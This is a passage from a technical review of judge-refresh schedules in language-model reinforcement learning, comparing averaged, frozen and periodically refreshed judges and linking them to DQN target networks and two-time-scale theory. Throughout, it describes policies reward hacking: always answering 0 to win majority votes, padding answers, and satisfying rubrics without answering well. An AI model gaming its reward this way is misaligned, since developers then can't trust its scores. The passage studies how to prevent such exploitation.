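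J-Zero continued to improve over ten iterations with 15 Solver steps between refreshes, whereas the policies that Wolf and colleagues carried from judge to judge broke down with 6,000 steps between them. The shorter interval may not explain the difference, because J-Zero also had a judge larger than its policy, while Wolf and colleagues used judges less than half the size of theirs. Neither study tested refreshing the judge every second or third round, or training it at every policy step. Both studies support refreshing a judge over freezing it when the new labels don't come from its own verdicts, but neither shows that one interval is better than another.

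## Judges that follow the model as a slow average

Some methods for training language models use the target network's soft update instead of replacing a judge at intervals. They keep a second copy of the policy, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the policy's weights over time, and use it to help compute the policy's reward. Wolf and colleagues also averaged weights, but from judges trained in different rounds.

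### How far the copy lags

With a mixing rate of m, the starting weights make up (1 − m)^n of the average after n steps. At a mixing rate of 0.001, their share is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000.

| Mixing rate | Starting weights' share after 100 steps | After 300 steps | After 1,000 steps | Hard-refresh interval with the same long-run average lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37% | 5% | under 0.01% | about 200 steps |
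| 0.005 | 61% | 22% | 0.7% | about 400 steps |
| 0.001 | 90% | 74% | 37% | about 2,000 steps |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 97% | 90% | about 20,000 steps |

A lag of 1,000 steps is short for a learner like DQN, which copied its weights every 10,000 steps. But many language-model runs last only a few hundred steps, over which a copy with a mixing rate of 0.001 barely changes. If the policy's weights move at a steady speed in one direction, that copy has covered only about 14% of the distance after 300 steps. A copy refreshed every 50 steps has covered about 84% by step 299, just before its next refresh. A soft update would need a mixing rate of about 0.04 to match that schedule's average lag of about 25 steps.

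These figures describe only the weights. A small change in a model's weights can change its answers a lot, so when a copy's weights have moved 14% of the way to the current policy's, its behaviour may have moved by more or less than that.

### Labels from an averaged teacher

In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics questions without using the known answers. An existing method, majority voting, has the policy write several answers to each question and treats the most common final answer as correct. The policy can exploit this by always giving the same wrong answer. In one example, a model worked through a fraction problem correctly, reached 142, and then wrote 0 as its final answer. If it gives 0 every time, 0 is treated as correct and every answer earns the full reward.

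Co-rewarding-II, one of the paper's methods, takes the vote away from the current policy:

1. The policy writes eight answers to a question.
2. The teacher, an averaged copy of the policy, writes eight answers of its own.
3. The teacher's most common final answer becomes the label.
4. Each of the policy's answers earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, and GRPO turns these rewards into advantages.
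5. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the policy's.

If the policy suddenly starts writing 0, the teacher's weights still mostly reflect the policy from before the change. The teacher's answers should still favour 142, so an answer of 0 earns no reward and doesn't become more common.

The mixing rate starts at 0.01 and falls along a cosine curve to 0.0001. In a 300-step run with one teacher update per step, the starting weights make up about 40% of the teacher after 100 steps and 22% at the end. The teacher changes substantially at first but very little over the last 100 steps, when it takes in only about 9% new weights.

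#### Averaged, frozen and current copies

Zhang and colleagues compared this teacher with a frozen one. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the individual scores. MATH and DAPO-14k are the training question sets. The "current policy" column shows results for ordinary majority voting, and the last column shows results for training with the known answers.

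| Policy and training set | Before training | Frozen teacher | Averaged teacher | Current policy | Known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, DAPO-14k | 31.2% | 58.5% | 61.3% | 57.9% | 65.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, DAPO-14k | 29.8% | 36.9% | 39.0% | 35.0% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, MATH | 31.2% | 58.5% | 60.3% | 58.6% | 60.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH | 29.8% | 39.3% | 40.6% | 38.8% | 39.7% |

The averaged teacher beat the frozen one by 1.3 to 2.8 points. In 32 comparisons, including tests of coding, instruction-following and general knowledge, it did better in 29, tied in one and did worse in two. This consistency is reassuring because each version has only one score. But training with the frozen teacher still produced 77–94% of the improvement in mathematics.

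Label accuracy helps explain the difference. On DAPO-14k, the averaged teacher's labels became steadily more accurate. The frozen teacher's accuracy stayed nearly flat, at about 25% for a 4B Qwen3 model. The current policy's labels improved briefly and then fell to almost 0% accuracy.

However, the comparison with a frozen teacher changes two things at once. To save memory, Zhang and colleagues use the same model as the teacher and as the reference for GRPO's KL penalty, so freezing the teacher also ties the policy more closely to its starting point. The penalty is small, but a moving reference could account for some of the gain, especially since Ackermann and colleagues found that resetting the reference during training helped.

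Majority voting is the closest thing to a teacher with no lag, and it can fail worse than the table shows. When trained this way on DAPO-14k, the 4B Qwen3 model scored 73.4% on MATH500 before its training collapsed and 2.8% afterwards. The table's DAPO-14k scores must also come from before the collapse.

Majority voting also differs from Co-rewarding-II in that it rewards the same eight answers it uses to choose the label. Co-rewarding-I, another of the paper's methods, helps separate this effect from the lag. It labels each question using the current policy's answers to a reworded version, so the votes come from separate answers but not from an older model. Its training stayed stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO-14k, where training with the averaged teacher remained stable. This suggests that the lag itself protects against collapse. The paper's main ablations don't vary the mixing rate,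 so they don't show how much lag is best.

### A baseline for useful thoughts

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use an averaged copy during pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. At one random position in each document, the policy writes 16 chains of thought about what comes next. After each one, the same network predicts the next token. The averaged copy predicts that token too, but sees only the document and not the thought. The reward is:

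reward = log(policy's probability for the true next token, given the thought) − log(averaged copy's probability for it, without the thought)

If the policy gives the true token a probability of 0.4 after the thought and the averaged copy gives it 0.2, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. A misleading thought that lowers the policy's probability to 0.1 earns −0.69. The true token comes from the text rather than from the model, so the policy can't earn a higher reward by becoming more confident in the wrong token.

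The mixing rate is 0.001. Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that a frozen copy would fall too far behind the policy to be a useful comparison. They say a copy with no lag would push the reward towards zero and encourage degenerate strategies. They compared four mixing rates on a 1.7B Qwen3 model but didn't test either extreme.

| Mixing rate | Mathematics | Science | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 45.20% | 36.31% | 38.82% |
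| 0.005 | 45.18% | 37.36% | 39.21% |
| 0.001 | 45.98% | 37.38% | 39.54% |
| 0.0005 | 45.64% | 36.84% | 39.20% |

Training was stable at every setting. Hatamizadeh and colleagues see a clear peak at 0.001, but overall scores differ by at most 0.72 points, and there is no measure of how much they would vary across repeated runs.

#### Why the baseline cancels out

The algorithm gives another reason to doubt that the mixing rate caused these differences. The policy learns from each thought's reward minus the average reward of the 16 thoughts at the same position. All 16 rewards include the same subtracted term, the averaged copy's log-probability, so it cancels out.

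For example, suppose four thoughts give the true token log-probabilities of −1.0, −1.2, −1.4 and −1.6. If the averaged copy's log-probability is −1.3, the rewards are 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3, with a mean of 0. If the copy predicts the token better, with a log-probability of −0.8, the rewards are −0.2, −0.4, −0.6 and −0.8, with a mean of −0.5. Subtracting the mean leaves 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3 in both cases. The algorithm then multiplies these differences by a constant that depends only on the number of thoughts.

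Under the published algorithm, frozen, averaged and current copies would therefore all give the policy the same updates. The differences between mixing rates would have to come from chance or from a code detail that the paper doesn't describe. The copy can still be used to measure whether the thoughts help, since a positive average reward means they improve on what a recent version of the model predicts without them.

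After training on a billion tokens with RLP, the 1.7B model averaged 36.0% across the paper's benchmarks, compared with 30.9% after ordinary pretraining on the same tokens. This supports rewarding thoughts that improve predictions, but it isn't evidence for averaging the baseline.

### Step-by-step rewards in a looped model

*LoopRPT* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar reward to looped language models, which pass their internal state through the same layers several times before predicting a token. The experiments use Ouro models, which can run up to four loops and learn when to stop early. The aim is to make good predictions in fewer loops.

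An averaged copy of the model, with a mixing rate of 0.005, acts as the teacher. For each document, the algorithm first selects the tokens about which the teacher is most uncertain. For each of these tokens, it finds the loop at which the teacher would stop and records the teacher's log-probability for the true token at that point. The policy's reward after loop k is:

reward = (policy's log-probability after loop k − teacher's log-probability at its stopping loop) − penalty × (k − teacher's stopping loop)

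Suppose the teacher would stop after three loops and give the true token a probability of 0.4. If the policy stops after two loops and gives that token 0.5, the reward for the better prediction is log(0.5/0.4), or about 0.22. With a penalty of 0.1 per loop, stopping one loop sooner adds 0.1, for a total of about 0.32.

The teacher's baseline cancels out here too. Tang and colleagues normalise the rewards across the loops for each token and across repeated attempts at the same token. Both steps subtract a mean, which removes the teacher's log-probability and stopping loop. The teacher can still affect training through its uncertainty, which determines which tokens the policy trains on and how large the penalty is, and through a separate loss that keeps the policy close to it.

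The paper's main ablations don't vary the mixing rate or replace the averaged teacher with a frozen or current copy. The closest test removes one of the teacher's roles, the selection of uncertain tokens. With early stopping, this change reduced the 1.4B model's average accuracy across three difficulty levels from 55.85% to 55.41%.

Tang and colleagues also compared LoopRPT with ordinary next-token training on the same data for the same number of steps. On the hardest tokens, the 2.6B model reached 37.2% with LoopRPT and 35.2% with ordinary training. This is evidence that the method as a whole helps, but the benefit of its averaged teacher remains untested.

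### Averaging compared with stepwise refresh

None of the three papers compares an averaged copy with one refreshed every few steps or rounds, so the likely differences between the two have to be worked out from how each schedule responds to the policy.

Averaging limits the damage from a brief failure. Suppose the policy goes wrong for 20 steps and then recovers. With a mixing rate of 0.01, weights from those steps make up at most 18% of the averaged copy. If the failure begins at a random point in the refresh interval, a hard refresh every 50 steps has a 40% chance of copying the faulty policy in full, which then serves as the judge for the next 50 steps. Otherwise, the refresh avoids the failure entirely.

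A judge that is refreshed periodically is easier to check, though, because it stays fixed between updates. An averaged judge changes after every training step, and a slow change in its standard could be harder to notice than a sudden jump at a refresh.

### Biases that averaging can't remove

Averaging smooths out errors that vary from step to step, but it doesn't correct an error that the policy makes consistently. Suppose three successive versions of a policy, used as judges, overrate long answers by 0.8, 1.2 and 1.0 points. If averaging their weights also averages their biases, the averaged judge still overrates long answers by 1 point.

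The same applies to the labels in Co-rewarding-II. If most of the teacher's answers to a question contain the same mistake, the vote makes that mistake the label. The policy then learns to repeat it, and the soft update mixes the policy's new weights into the teacher. A lower mixing rate slows this cycle, but the vote provides no way to identify the mistake.

In all three methods, the copy improves only as the policy gets better at solving problems or predicting text, because no part of the training teaches it to evaluate answers. RLP and LoopRPT can check a prediction against the true next token, while Co-rewarding-II has no true answer to check against but can count matching final answers. Eight essays on the same subject would have no shared final answer to count, so an averaged copy would have to judge which was best. None of the three papers tests whether it could.

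## How long the interval between refreshes should be

If a developer waits a long time between judge updates, the policy has more time to exploit the judge, and the judge has more time to become stale. If the updates are too frequent, the policy barely responds to one judge before the next replaces it, and each new judge may have few new examples to learn from. The best interval is therefore probably somewhere in between, but this reasoning doesn't show where.

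### How a judge goes stale

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive a limit on how far a stale judge's scores can stray from the truth. They assume that every answer has a true quality between 0 and 1, which the judge tries to predict. Then, over the current policy's answers:

|average judge score − average true quality| ≤ C × E

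E is the judge's typical error on its own training data, the square root of its mean squared error. C, the *coverage coefficient*, measures how far the policy's answers have moved from that data. It is based on the ratio of the probability that the policy writes an answer to that answer's probability in the training data. C is the square root of the average squared ratio over the training data. If the two distributions match, C is 1. It grows quickly when the policy often writes answers that were rare in the training data.

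Suppose 1% of the training answers use a trick. The judge overrates those answers by 0.5 and scores all the others perfectly, so E is 0.05. The table shows what happens as the policy learns the trick.

| Policy's answers that use the trick | C | Limit on the average error | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 1.35 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 25% | 2.61 | 0.13 | 0.125 |
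| 50% | 5.02 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A refresh can lower C by adding the policy's current answers to the training data. If half the new data comes from the original mix and half from the policy in the last row, C falls from 5.02 to 1.15. If the training data consists of T equal batches and one comes from the current policy, C is at most √T at the refresh. Pooling four rounds of data, as Wolf and colleagues did, therefore keeps C at 2 or below until the policy changes again.

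But frequent refreshes can raise E. Suppose a developer spreads a fixed number of labels over twice as many refreshes and trains each judge only on the latest batch. Each judge then has half as many labels. If its error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, E rises by 41%, and the shorter interval tightens the limit only if it cuts C by more than 29%.

Changes in the questions can also make a judge stale. Tang, Chen and He show that C is at most the product of one factor for the shift in questions and another for the shift in answers. A system like J-Zero, which keeps generating new tasks, can increase both.

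The bound is too loose to set an interval, and the paper doesn't derive one. C is always at least e^(KL/2), where KL is the distance in nats between the policy's answers and the training data. At 5 nats, C is at least 12, so even when E is 0.05, the bound allows an average error of 0.6 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. At the 200 nats where Wolf and colleagues saw their first policies collapse, the bound doesn't rule out any average error on that scale.

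### The EvoLM ablation

Li and colleagues tested five refresh intervals in EvoLM, where an 8B Qwen3 language model answers questions and writes a rubric for each one, and a frozen 1.7B model scores the answers against the rubric. Training alternates between K steps for the policy and K steps for the rubric writer, so the refresh interval is K policy steps.

In the rubric phase, the model writes several rubrics for a question, and the scorer applies each one to the same pair of answers. A rubric earns:

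0.7 × (score of the better answer − score of the worse answer) + 0.3 if its format is valid

In the interval ablation, each pair contains one answer from the current policy and one from the policy 20 to 100 steps earlier, and the method labels the newer answer as better. This requires no human labels, but it works only while the policy is improving. If the policy starts to pad its answers, the newer answer will usually be the padded one, and training will reward rubrics that favour padding.

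The table shows the policy's average score on 12 benchmarks and the rubrics' accuracy at picking the better answer on RewardBench 2, a separate test of judges.

| Rubric writer | Policy average | Rubric accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained | 67.5% | 26.2% |
| Trained first, then frozen (two versions) | 68.0%, 68.3% | 47.2%, 46.0% |
| K = 2 | 67.9% | 46.4% |
| K = 10 | 68.5% | 44.5% |
| K = 20 | 68.6% | 46.9% |
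| K = 50 | 69.3% | 46.0% |
| K = 100 | 68.7% | 48.5% |

Li and colleagues suggest that K = 2 gives neither the policy nor the rubric writer time to converge, while K = 100 leaves the rubric writer training on an increasingly stale policy. But the spread across values of K is only 1.4 points, and they describe policy quality as "remarkably robust to most choices", including K. A clear strength of the design is that the two phases are equally long, so changing K doesn't change the balance between policy training and rubric training.

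#### How firm the peak is

The paper gives one score for each K, without repeated runs or error bars. The K = 50 score comes from the main run, which is also the reference in ablations of the scorer's size, the source of the labels and the age gap between paired answers. The main run has the highest policy average in all of these ablations, which could be due to good tuning or one lucky run. The scores for the other values of K rise from 67.9% to 68.5% and then barely change.

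The ablation of the scorer's size also suggests that differences of a point or more can arise by chance. As the scorer grows from 0.6B to 32B parameters, the policy averages 67.9%, 69.3%, 66.5%, 67.1%, 69.0% and 67.7%, with no obvious pattern.

About half of the gap between K = 2 and K = 50 comes from a single coding benchmark, HumanEval+, where K = 2 scores 77.9% and K = 50 scores 86.2%. Chen and colleagues later compared similar methods on eight of the 12 benchmarks, excluding HumanEval+. On those eight, the individual scores average 71.2% for K = 2, 71.7% for K = 10 and 71.3% for K = 50, while one of the frozen rubric writers averages 71.8%. The best interval, and even the case for refreshing at all, therefore depends on which benchmarks are included.

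The frozen rubric writers also learned from different kinds of pairs than the refreshed one, because labels based on timing need a changing policy. In one kind, the worse answer responds to a question that the model inferred from the better answer. In the other, the policy receives a rubric before writing the better answer but not before writing the worse one. When Li and colleagues used these pairs with alternating training, both policies averaged 68.6%, compared with 68.0% and 68.3% for the frozen versions. With the kind of label held constant, refreshing therefore added only 0.6 and 0.3 points.

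#### Whether the judge really stays fixed

The paper describes the rubric writer as frozen during the policy phase. But in the main setup the rubric writer and the policy share one set of weights, and the paper doesn't mention a saved copy of the rubric writer. Without one, every policy step also changes the model that writes the rubrics. K would then control how long the model trains in each role, rather than how long the judge stays the same.

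A version with two separate models, which can keep the rubric writer completely fixed, also averaged 69.3%. So sharing weights seems to do little harm, but the interval ablation covers only the shared model.

The training system may also put K = 2 at a disadvantage. To keep the hardware busy, it generates answers up to four steps before training on them. If the ablation used the same system, a two-step phase was shorter than this delay, so the model could have trained on answers generated before the last switch.

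### A sharper peak in training agents

*SkillRubric* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect in agents that use tools such as web search and a code interpreter to answer questions about images. The system stores a set of skills, each with written guidance for the policy and a rubric for checking the policy's work. Another language model revises the guidance and the rubrics in turn, with H policy steps between revisions. The model that applies the rubrics never changes.

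The table shows average success rates on eight benchmarks.

| Schedule | Qwen3-VL 8B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No revisions | 13.58% | 25.49% |
| H = 5 | 14.57% | 26.31% |
| H = 10 | 17.88% | 28.79% |
| H = 20 | 16.17% | 26.97% |
| H = 10, rubrics only | 16.33% | 26.28% |
| H = 10, guidance only | 16.86% | 26.69% |

For both policies, H = 10 did best, followed by 20, 5 and no revisions. The order was the same on the four benchmarks that supplied training tasks and on the four that didn't. Jiang and colleagues suggest that after five steps the policy may fail because it is still adjusting to the last revision, while 20 steps leave new kinds of failure uncorrected for too long.

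This is more consistent than the EvoLM result, although the paper reports no repeated training runs. It is also less direct evidence about judges, because the interval applied to the guidance as well as the rubrics, and the policy reads the guidance in both training and testing. Revising only the rubrics every 10 steps improved on making no revisions by 2.75 and 0.79 points, but the paper doesn't test other intervals for rubrics alone, so the peak at H = 10 could come mainly from the guidance.

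Two safeguards also limit the damage from a badly timed revision. First, the policy earns a separate reward for the final outcome, which a fixed evaluator determines without the rubrics. Second, the system tests each new rubric on saved attempts and adopts it only if it agrees with the outcomes better than the current one does. It rejects the new rubric if the improvement comes from making every criterion easier.

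### Sarr's toy experiment

Sarr (2026), in *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, made the problem small enough to measure without sampling error. The policy writes four-token sequences from an eight-token vocabulary, so there are 8⁴ = 4,096 possible outputs. Each output has a fixed true quality that the judge never sees in the ordinary runs. The policy and the judge are both small recurrent networks, and the judge starts with a partly accurate ranking of the outputs.

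Because a computer can list every output, Sarr could calculate the policy's exact average quality and the exact rank correlation between the judge's scores and the truth. A correlation of 1 means the judge ranks all 4,096 outputs correctly.

| Judge | Final quality | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Updated after every policy update | 1.594 | 0.449 |
| Frozen | 1.610 | 0.718 |
| Updated once per 10 policy updates | 1.912 | 0.674 |
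| The same, with periodic corrections from true labels | 1.977 | 0.715 |
| Average of several judges | 1.747 | 0.480 |
| Periodically reset towards its starting state | 1.770 | 0.718 |
| Continuously corrected with the true quality | 2.214 | 0.993 |

With an update every time, quality rose in the first iteration and then barely improved, while the judge's scores for the policy's outputs kept climbing. By the third iteration, the policy wrote nearly the same output every time, so it had little chance of finding a better one. With slower updates, the judge stayed more accurate and the policy's outputs stayed varied for longer. Slower updates also closed about half the gap between the baseline and the judge with continuous access to the truth.

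The judge's accuracy alone didn't determine the quality of the policy. The frozen judge and the reset judge had the same correlation, but their policies differed in quality by 0.16. The judge with slow updates was slightly less accurate than either but produced a better policy than both. This is the expected result if freezing and constant updating both have drawbacks, since slow updating falls between them.

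Part of the gain from slower updates may come from avoiding one bad run. Sarr ran the baseline with five random seeds, and one run ended far below the others. Averaging several judges removed that outlier and raised mean quality to 1.747, but didn't raise the level the other runs reached. By that comparison, roughly half of the gain could come from greater reliability and the rest from better policies.

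The experiment also provides little evidence about the best interval. Sarr tried one judge update per 2, 5 and 10 policy updates, but reports results only for 10, which did best. Since 10 was the longest interval tested without corrections, the optimum could be longer. The frozen judge's result suggests only that an extremely long interval would lose the advantage.

A judge updated one-tenth as often may also get one-tenth as much training. It's unclear from the write-up whether the less frequent updates were larger to compensate. If they weren't, a smaller learning rate for the judge might have worked as well as a longer interval. A fair test would give every judge the same total number of training steps. EvoLM's equal phases do this in relative terms, by keeping judge training in proportion to policy training.

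### Why step counts don't transfer

The best refresh interval was 50 policy steps in EvoLM and 10 in SkillRubric, but the steps differ in size. An EvoLM step uses 512 answers (eight for each of 64 questions), so 50 steps cover 25,600 answers. A SkillRubric step uses 64 attempts, so 10 steps cover only 640, although each attempt may involve many tool calls. The two intervals are much closer as a share of the whole run, at 10% of EvoLM's 500 policy steps and 8% of SkillRubric's roughly 125. With only two systems and a few settings in each, this similarity could easily be a coincidence.

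How far a policy moves between refreshes also depends on its learning rate. If the policy moves steadily in one direction, doubling the learning rate increases the distance about as much as doubling the interval. For small movements, KL grows with the square of that distance, so either change roughly quadruples the KL. A weaker KL penalty or a narrower set of questions can also make the policy move further in the same number of steps.

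The quality of the labels may determine how short the interval can be. The *Cooper* paper credits its judge's stability under constant updates to reliable labels. If most updates correct the judge, waiting between them has little benefit. In Sarr's baseline, where the judge had no access to the truth, frequent updates made the judge worse.

The maximum interval depends on the judge's weaknesses. Wang's small judges were substantially fooled within 13 to 49 steps, so an interval of 50 steps would have been too long for any of them. A judge that supplies only part of the reward, as in SkillRubric, may need refreshing less often.

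Some systems train the judge alongside the policy instead of holding it fixed between refreshes. *EvoRubrics* (2026) updates the policy and the rubric writer in every step, using the same questions, so that each trains against the other's latest version. The paper presents this as an improvement on updating once per epoch (one pass through the training data). *ARCO* (2026) trains an agent and its evaluator on the same attempts, but for the first few epochs the policy learns only from final outcomes, which gives the evaluator time to improve before its scores affect the policy. This delay suggests that the right schedule can change during a run, which a fixed interval can't accommodate.

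### Refreshing when a measurement calls for it

Instead of counting steps, a developer can refresh the judge when a measurement shows that it needs updating. Chen and colleagues built such a system, called RACE, on EvoLM's design, with the same 8B model and frozen 1.7B scorer. It works as follows:

1. After each policy step, the system finds the share of questions on which the eight answers all score about the same and their average is high.
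2. It smooths this share over recent steps. When the result reaches a threshold, initially 40%, policy training pauses and rubric training begins.
3. Policy training resumes when the rubric writer's average reward over five steps is no more than 0.005 above its average over the previous five. This threshold can also change during training.

The system also excludes a question from the policy's updates when its answers receive nearly equal scores. If those answers differ in content, the system saves the highest- and lowest-scoring ones to train the rubric writer. If they are nearly identical, it discards them, because a better rubric couldn't separate them.

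The table compares schedules by the policy's average score on eight benchmarks and the rubrics' accuracy on RewardBench 2. All versions keep the sorting of questions.

| Schedule | Policy average | Rubric accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered, with adjustable thresholds | 73.0% | 49.2% |
| Triggered, with fixed thresholds | 72.1% | 47.1% |
| Random phase lengths | 71.4% | 45.3% |
| Fixed phases of 50 steps each | 71.3% | 44.3% |

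These results favour the trigger, but the comparison changes more than the timing. RACE adjusts its thresholds to keep policy phases near 25 steps and rubric phases near 12, so its trigger also roughly controls how long each phase lasts. Its policy phases averaged 27.0 steps in the first half of training and 21.4 in the second. A fixed schedule of 25 policy steps and 12 rubric steps would show how much the trigger itself adds, but the ablation doesn't include one.

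The two schedules also give the rubric writer different amounts of training. For 500 policy steps, RACE used about 200 rubric steps, while equal phases use 500. Since the roles share weights, the extra rubric training might have interfered with the policy. When Chen and colleagues lowered RACE's targets to 10 and 5 steps, the policy's average fell to 71.4%, about the same as with fixed phases, so the timescale still mattered even with a trigger. They ran the full system three times but took the results for competing methods from earlier reports.

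#### What the trigger can miss

RACE's trigger responds when the scores cluster near the top. In 95.5% of the groups with identical scores, every answer scored at least 0.8. The answers might all be good, or the policy might have learned to satisfy the rubric without answering well. The trigger can't distinguish these cases, and it might never respond to an exploit that leaves the scores spread out.

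Choosing a better refresh interval can't prevent judge drift, because the refresh uses no outside signal. The old rubric's scores determine the order of each training pair, and a new rubric gets a higher reward for widening the score gap in the same direction.

#### Distance and held-out labels

The developer can also schedule refreshes by how far the policy has moved since the last one. This involves saving a copy of the policy at each refresh and tracking the current policy's KL divergence from it, using the probabilities that both models assign to new answers. With a threshold of 2 nats, for example, the next refresh would come sooner if the policy moved quickly and later if it moved slowly. This adjusts for batch size and learning rate, but the threshold still needs testing.

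Distance shows that the judge is scoring unfamiliar answers, but it doesn't show whether the judge is scoring them badly. The judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* stayed well calibrated as its policy changed, so a refresh based on distance alone could have needlessly replaced a good judge.

Comparing the judge's verdicts with held-out human labels tests its accuracy directly. Suppose the judge agrees with people on 80% of comparisons just after a refresh. In a sample of 100 new comparisons, chance alone typically moves that figure by about 4 points. A fall to 70% would be a strong reason to refresh, but a fall to 76% could easily be chance, and it would take more labels to tell.

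The comparisons must include the current policy's answers, because the fixed test set in *Cooper* did not reveal that the policy would exploit the frozen judge. The developer should also keep some labels out of the judge's training data, because the judge's agreement with labels it was trained on would overstate its accuracy.

These papers don't compare either trigger with a fixed interval. A developer could use the two together. The distance measure needs no labels, so the developer could use it to decide when to pay for a new batch of human comparisons, then replace the judge only if those comparisons showed that its accuracy had fallen.

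## Where the comparison with target networks holds and where it fails

Delaying updates works in much the same way for target networks and model judges, but a bad update has different consequences. DQN copies its live weights into the target network on a fixed schedule, without checking whether the new copy is better than the old one. It can do this because the game keeps supplying real rewards, which usually correct a bad copy. A developer who replaces a judge without a check may have no comparable source of correction.

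### The two loops part by part

| | Target network | Refreshed judge |
|---|---|---|
| What is delayed | A copy of the value network | The judge |
| What keeps moving | The live value network | The policy and the answers it writes |
| What a refresh does | Copies the live weights | Trains a new judge on recent answers, or copies the policy |
| What the delay prevents | A gradient step that shifts its own target | A reward that changes while the policy is learning from it |
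| What corrects errors | The reward in every target | Outside labels, if there are any |
| What follows an overestimate | The learner takes the overrated action and observes the real reward | The policy earns a high score and repeats the answer |

The comparison holds in one respect, which is that both loops contain two changing functions that depend on each other. A Q-learner's estimates depend on its targets, which depend on its earlier estimates. A policy's answers depend on the judge's scores, and an updated judge's scores depend on the answers it learned from. In both cases, freezing one function for an interval gives the other a fixed objective and weakens the feedback between them.

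In ordinary Q-learning, a gradient step can immediately move its own target, because the same weights produce both the estimate and the target. But a separate judge doesn't change when the policy takes a step. The policy can influence it only through the answers in the judge's next training set. The resemblance to Q-learning is closer when the policy and the judge share weights, as in SERL.

### Where corrections come from

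Suppose reaching the exit of a corridor gives 10 points, and a target network starts by valuing every square at 50. Moving from the last square to the exit ends the game, so the last square's target is 10 whatever the network estimates. With a discount of 0.9, the target for the square before it starts at 45. After one thorough fit and a refresh, it becomes 9, which is correct. Each further refresh corrects another square, and the discount shrinks any error that passes back by 10%. A reward of zero also helps, because it shows that a step gave no points.

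A judge retrained on its own verdicts has no equivalent of the reward:

value target = reward + discount × delayed estimate

self-trained judge's target = old judge's score

Any judge, good or bad, can satisfy the second equation by not changing, and this is the most important difference between the two settings. If the old judge overrates padded answers by 1 point, a new judge that copies its scores exactly will overrate them by 1 point too. A longer interval gives the policy a steadier reward but gives the judge no new information about quality.

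A judge can improve a little by making better use of what it already has, as Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model did, but it cannot detect a bias that all its verdicts share.

Labels that don't come from the judge supply the missing term, as J-Zero's ordered pairs and the gold model's labels in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues did. But the timing still differs from DQN, where rewards reach the live network at every gradient step. A refresh in DQN only passes on what that network has already learned, so a longer interval slows the spread of information. When people label answers once a week, the correction can't reach the judge until the refresh, so a longer interval delays the correction itself.

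### A policy that searches for errors

Fellows and colleagues' stability theory covers a learner that evaluates a fixed policy, so the network's overestimates don't steer the policy towards the overestimated states. A judge's scores, by contrast, determine which answers the policy writes next, so training pushes the policy towards any answers that the judge mistakenly scores too high.

Q-learning is closer to training a policy against a model judge, because it takes the highest estimate and therefore favours overrated actions. If its estimate for a dead end is 50 points, the learner will go there, receive nothing, and lower the estimate at the next update. When a policy finds an answer that the judge overrates, however, it receives the high score, which makes the answer more common. Q-learning's protection depends on having data about the overrated action, which the one-weight learner that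 no refresh interval could fix lacked.

A stable judge may still be unsafe. When a target network stops changing, it has usually settled near a solution to the value equation. But if a judge stops changing because each new version copies the previous one's verdicts, the policy can keep exploiting the same flaws.

### Two learners at different speeds

Another precedent comes from the mathematics of algorithms that take small, noisy steps. *Two-time-scale stochastic approximation* describes two such algorithms that affect each other, one of which slows down relative to the other:

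fast ← fast + a × (h(fast, slow) + noise)

slow ← slow + b × (g(fast, slow) + noise)

The functions h and g give the average direction of each step. The step sizes a and b both shrink towards zero, but b shrinks fast enough that b/a does too. If a is n^−0.6 and b is 1/n at step n, the slow learner's step size is 16% of the fast learner's after 100 steps and 2.5% after 10,000.

Borkar (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*, restates his 1997 result. The slow learner barely changes while the fast one updates, so the fast learner has time to settle. The slow learner then updates as if the fast one had already settled. Both converge if each has a unique stable resting point under these conditions and some further assumptions hold.

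*Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) motivates two-time-scale updates by comparing them with an algorithm that calls an inner routine at every step. Instead of running the routine almost to completion each time, a programmer can run it alongside the outer algorithm, with the routine updating faster. According to *Convergence rate of linear two-time-scale stochastic approximation*, this has a similar effect to holding the slow variable fixed and running the fast one forever. Continuous updates at well-separated speeds can therefore approximate training in long rounds.

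Refreshing a target network at a fixed interval of k steps does not make it slower than the live network over a long run, because its parameters still move as far. Fellows and colleagues contrast this fixed schedule with a two-time-scale scheme, which can improve long-run convergence when step sizes shrink to zero.

#### A judge that learns faster than the policy

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) applied the theory to generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator learns to make artificial images that a discriminator classifies as real, while the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. A GAN is closer to a judge and a policy than DQN is, because the discriminator supplies the generator's training signal and training the generator finds the discriminator's mistakes.

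The discriminator normally learns faster than the generator. Heusel and colleagues explain that the discriminator must learn a new pattern before the generator can learn it from the discriminator. If the generator changes too fast, it keeps moving the discriminator into unfamiliar regions before using what the discriminator has already learned. They prove that, under their assumptions, training on separate time scales converges to a point where neither network can improve its own objective with a small change. If both networks learn on the same time scale, theory guarantees only that they keep returning to a possibly very large region around the solution. Separate learning rates also produced better results than ordinary training in their experiments on images and text.

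So the GAN precedent makes the evaluator fast, while a target network makes it slow. A small example shows why the order can matter. Let p be the excess length of a policy's answers and q the judge's penalty for length. Padding tends to reinforce itself, but the penalty pushes it down:

q ← q + a × (3p − q)

p ← p + b × (2p − q)

| Judge's step size (a) | Policy's step size (b) | Long-run behaviour |
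|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | Padding shrinks by about 1.6% per step |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Padding swings between too much and too little, growing by about 5% per step |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | Padding grows by about 18% per step |

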